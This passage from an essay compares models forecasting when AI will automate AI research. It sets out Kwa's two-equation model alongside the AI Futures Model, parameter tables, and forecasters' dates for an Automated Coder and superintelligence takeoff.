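times as long as the one before. With the median estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the last and taste alone can't sustain an acceleration. But Lifland's ranges are wide, and the condition holds in 38 percent of the simulations.

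The forecasters disagree about m, which depends on how fast AI taste improves, measured in standard deviations of human taste, and on how much more valuable the best researchers are than the median. The table gives the values of m implied by their estimates from 2026, with β held at 0.315.

| Forecaster | Speed at which AI taste improves | Best researcher relative to median | m | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
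|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before revising | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, after revising | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Brendan Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

In the same model, progress slows down with Lifland's numbers and speeds up with Halstead's and Kokotajlo's. The evidence can't settle which result is right. The forecasters based their first estimates of the speed on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures, and Lifland's revision followed a still unpublished evaluation of research taste.

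Kwa doubted that taste can be extrapolated so far above the human range. The model's rule implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's. Lifland replied that the full model slows this growth as taste approaches a limit, and that a survey of 12 people roughly supported the rule within the human range. Another critic objected that researchers acquire taste by watching experiments succeed and fail, and that old lessons lose value as the field moves on. If so, a shortage of chips for experiments would also slow the growth of taste, and "taste alone" would be a misleading description of the loop.

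### What Kwa kept

Kwa's model consists of two equations. With A again standing for software efficiency, they are

dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

f/(1 − f) = (C × A/E)^v

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) measure how much labour and computing power speed up research. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation advances beyond that point.

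People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, people work on the remaining 10 percent and get through them ten times as fast. This is the weak-link limit (σ = 0) from Jones and Tonetti's work.

| In the AI Futures Model | In Kwa's model | Kwa's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste is a separate skill | No separate taste | Early taste resembles the planning that coding already involves |
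| Time horizons determine the date of automation | Software efficiency grows fivefold a year at the start | Horizons are poorly defined for very long tasks |
| AI eventually does all coding | AI approaches 100 percent of research but never gets there | Caution |
| σ between coding tasks is 0.33 | σ between research tasks is 0 | Caution |
| σ between labour and computing power is about 0.87 | σ is 1 | The ratio of the two changes too little for it to matter |

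Most of these changes delay automation, but the last one brings it forward. Lifland accepted that change for Kwa's model but not for the longer model, where full automation of coding makes labour far more abundant relative to chips.

Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and that staff double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10 percent a year. He takes the other inputs from ranges he calls educated guesses.

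### A slower rate of automation

Suppose AI can do 37.5 percent of research tasks in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range. The ratio f/(1 − f) is then 0.6, and it must rise 165-fold for AI to do 99 percent. The effective compute this takes depends on v, and Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. At the midpoint of 2.85, effective compute must grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about 2 million. At 3.6, the factor is about 96 million.

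The table shows numerical solutions of the two equations with all other parameters at the middle of their ranges. In the last column, 1/v is 2.85, but automation beyond the starting level does not help research any further.

| Share of AI research automated | 1/v = 2.85 | 1/v = 3.6 | 1/v = 2.85, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 77% | 70% | 76% |
| January 2030 | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| January 2032 | 98.2% | 95.1% | 97.5% |
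| January 2034 | 99.4% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Reaches 99% | early 2033 | late 2035 | autumn 2033 |

Slower automation delays the milestone by almost three years. This fits Kwa's sensitivity analysis, in which the median date moves into 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. A high β also delays automation, though a β of 0.9 still gives a median date in 2034. The other parameters have modest effects.

Switching off the feedback delays the milestone by only about nine months. In the central solution, research output is nearly 600 times its starting level by 2035. More chips account for a factor of 112, more staff for 1.75 and further automation for 3. The milestone's date therefore depends mostly on how many chips Kwa assumes companies will buy and on the relationship between effective compute and automation.

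The equations also rule out a software intelligence explosion. With staff and chips held constant, better software raises the growth rate of A through automation, with an exponent of at most α × v, and progress accelerates only if this product exceeds β. Kwa's ranges allow a product of at most 0.35 × 0.67 = 0.23 and a β of at least 0.3, so no combination of parameters passes the test. By comparison, 38 percent of Lifland's simulations pass the test for taste alone. Kwa acknowledges that the model concerns the time until AI automates its own research, and that takeoff could be faster than it implies if superhuman taste made research far more efficient.

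### Where the forecasts differ

| | AI Futures Model, with Lifland's inputs of December 2025 | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Automated Coder | 99 percent of AI research automated |
| Median date | late 2030 | late 2032 |
| From Automated Coder to superintelligence | 5 years in the median simulation, under 1 year in 26 percent | no forecast |

Most of the two-year gap in the dates probably comes from different definitions. Kwa has equated 95 percent automation of research in his model with roughly full automation of coding in the longer model, whose 105 percent ceiling makes the last tasks easier to automate. In the central solution above, AI passes 95 percent in the spring of 2030, a few months before Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, and then takes nearly three years to go from 95 to 99 percent.

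The shorter model leaves out taste, so it can't forecast takeoff or be used to study how the speed of takeoff relates to when AI learns to code. In the longer model, simulations in which AI learns to code earlier also tend to have faster takeoffs. Among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent have doublings that shorten at least as fast as in the forecasters' *AI 2027* model, compared with 17 percent of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure that the connection is real, since a late takeoff would have far more chips to draw on.

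Changing parameters moved the longer model's dates about as much as replacing the model did. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively because of new data on time horizons. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one, which by itself moves the date about six months earlier at a doubling time of 4 months.

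The assumption that horizon doublings get easier matters even more. Kwa found that varying it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo reported in December that a plain exponential trend would delay his date by five years, to 2034, but only to 2030 if the doubling time were about 4 months. Leaving out time horizons, as Kwa did, therefore removed the largest source of uncertainty about the date. One critic said this was no improvement in itself, because precise models tend to make people overconfident. Kwa answered that researchers could directly measure how much AI speeds up their work, which would avoid the poorly understood link between horizons and automation.

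### Details that turned out to matter

The forecasters' earlier model shows the risk of dropping mechanisms too freely. Their *AI 2027* model, with median inputs, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicts one in December 2031. About two years of the difference come from early automation having a smaller effect in the new model. The old model ignored the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and a bug made it overstate how much AI would speed up research between present systems and a superhuman coder. Adding computing power for experiments to the model accounts for roughly another year, slower growth in chips and staff for a year, and new parameter estimates for the rest.

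Outside critics had found some of the problems earlier. AI Futures Project accepted in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the old model had outright errors. Correcting the problems identified by the pseudonymous blogger titotal and another critic moved one version's median from August 2027 to November 2029.

Lifland also adjusts the new model's results by hand. In December 2025 he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to account for possible mistakes and because data might run short. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43 to 60 percent, since the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. These adjustments are as large as the differences between many of the models.

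Lifland thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. Another reader added tighter bottlenecks to the equations and was surprised that they delayed automation by only about two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power mattered much more. Kwa suggested that he and economists such as Jones and Tonetti disagree mainly about whether AI research is much easier to automate than tasks in the rest of the economy.

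Neither model has a track record to test. Kwa considers a backtest infeasible because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. He still expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. That claim is stronger than his results support, because his sensitivity analysis gives later dates when automation is slow and ideas quickly get harder to find, and his forecast depends heavily on the future supply of chips.

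### Three parameters and three matching dates

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project made its own short model for the Automated Coder. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

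log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

If the initial uplift were 1.2, it would take 33 months. If it were 4, as Anthropic's staff had estimated, it would take 13.

The forecasters report that this formula gives similar results to the full model. They also changed the full model so that it could use uplift or AI companies' revenue instead of time horizons, and gave uplift the most weight. Their main objection to time horizons, much like Kwa's, was that nobody knows what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does.

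All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is a weak reason for confidence, because the methods share the same assumptions about the growth of effective compute and the same people chose the inputs for all of them. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the three-parameter model before choosing his uplift inputs for the full model.

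Kwa's agreement with the longer model deserves the same caution. He took its basic structure, approximated its figures for computing power after 2030, and drew his ranges partly from other timelines models. If investment in chips collapsed in 2028, both forecasts would be wrong. GATE is a more independent comparison, because it estimates the computing power needed for full automation from the human brain and evolution. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median inputs lead to a forecast of 2034 for AI that can do almost everything, but GATE also relies on rapid growth in computing power.

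The same revision made the full model simulate the training run needed to put software improvements to use, which lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff. Ord found that continuous equations leave out this delay. The three-parameter formula stops when the Automated Coder arrives, so the change could not have altered the arrival date it gives for a given set of inputs.

Evidence from 2026 may already be hard to reconcile with Kwa's equations. In the central solution, growth in software efficiency slows from fivefold a year in January 2026 to about 4.3-fold a year by January 2027, because ideas get harder to find faster than automation and new chips can compensate. Kwa's initial fivefold rate may include some of the acceleration since October 2025 that METR later found at Anthropic, but if the rate has kept rising since January 2026, the feedback is stronger than his ranges allow.
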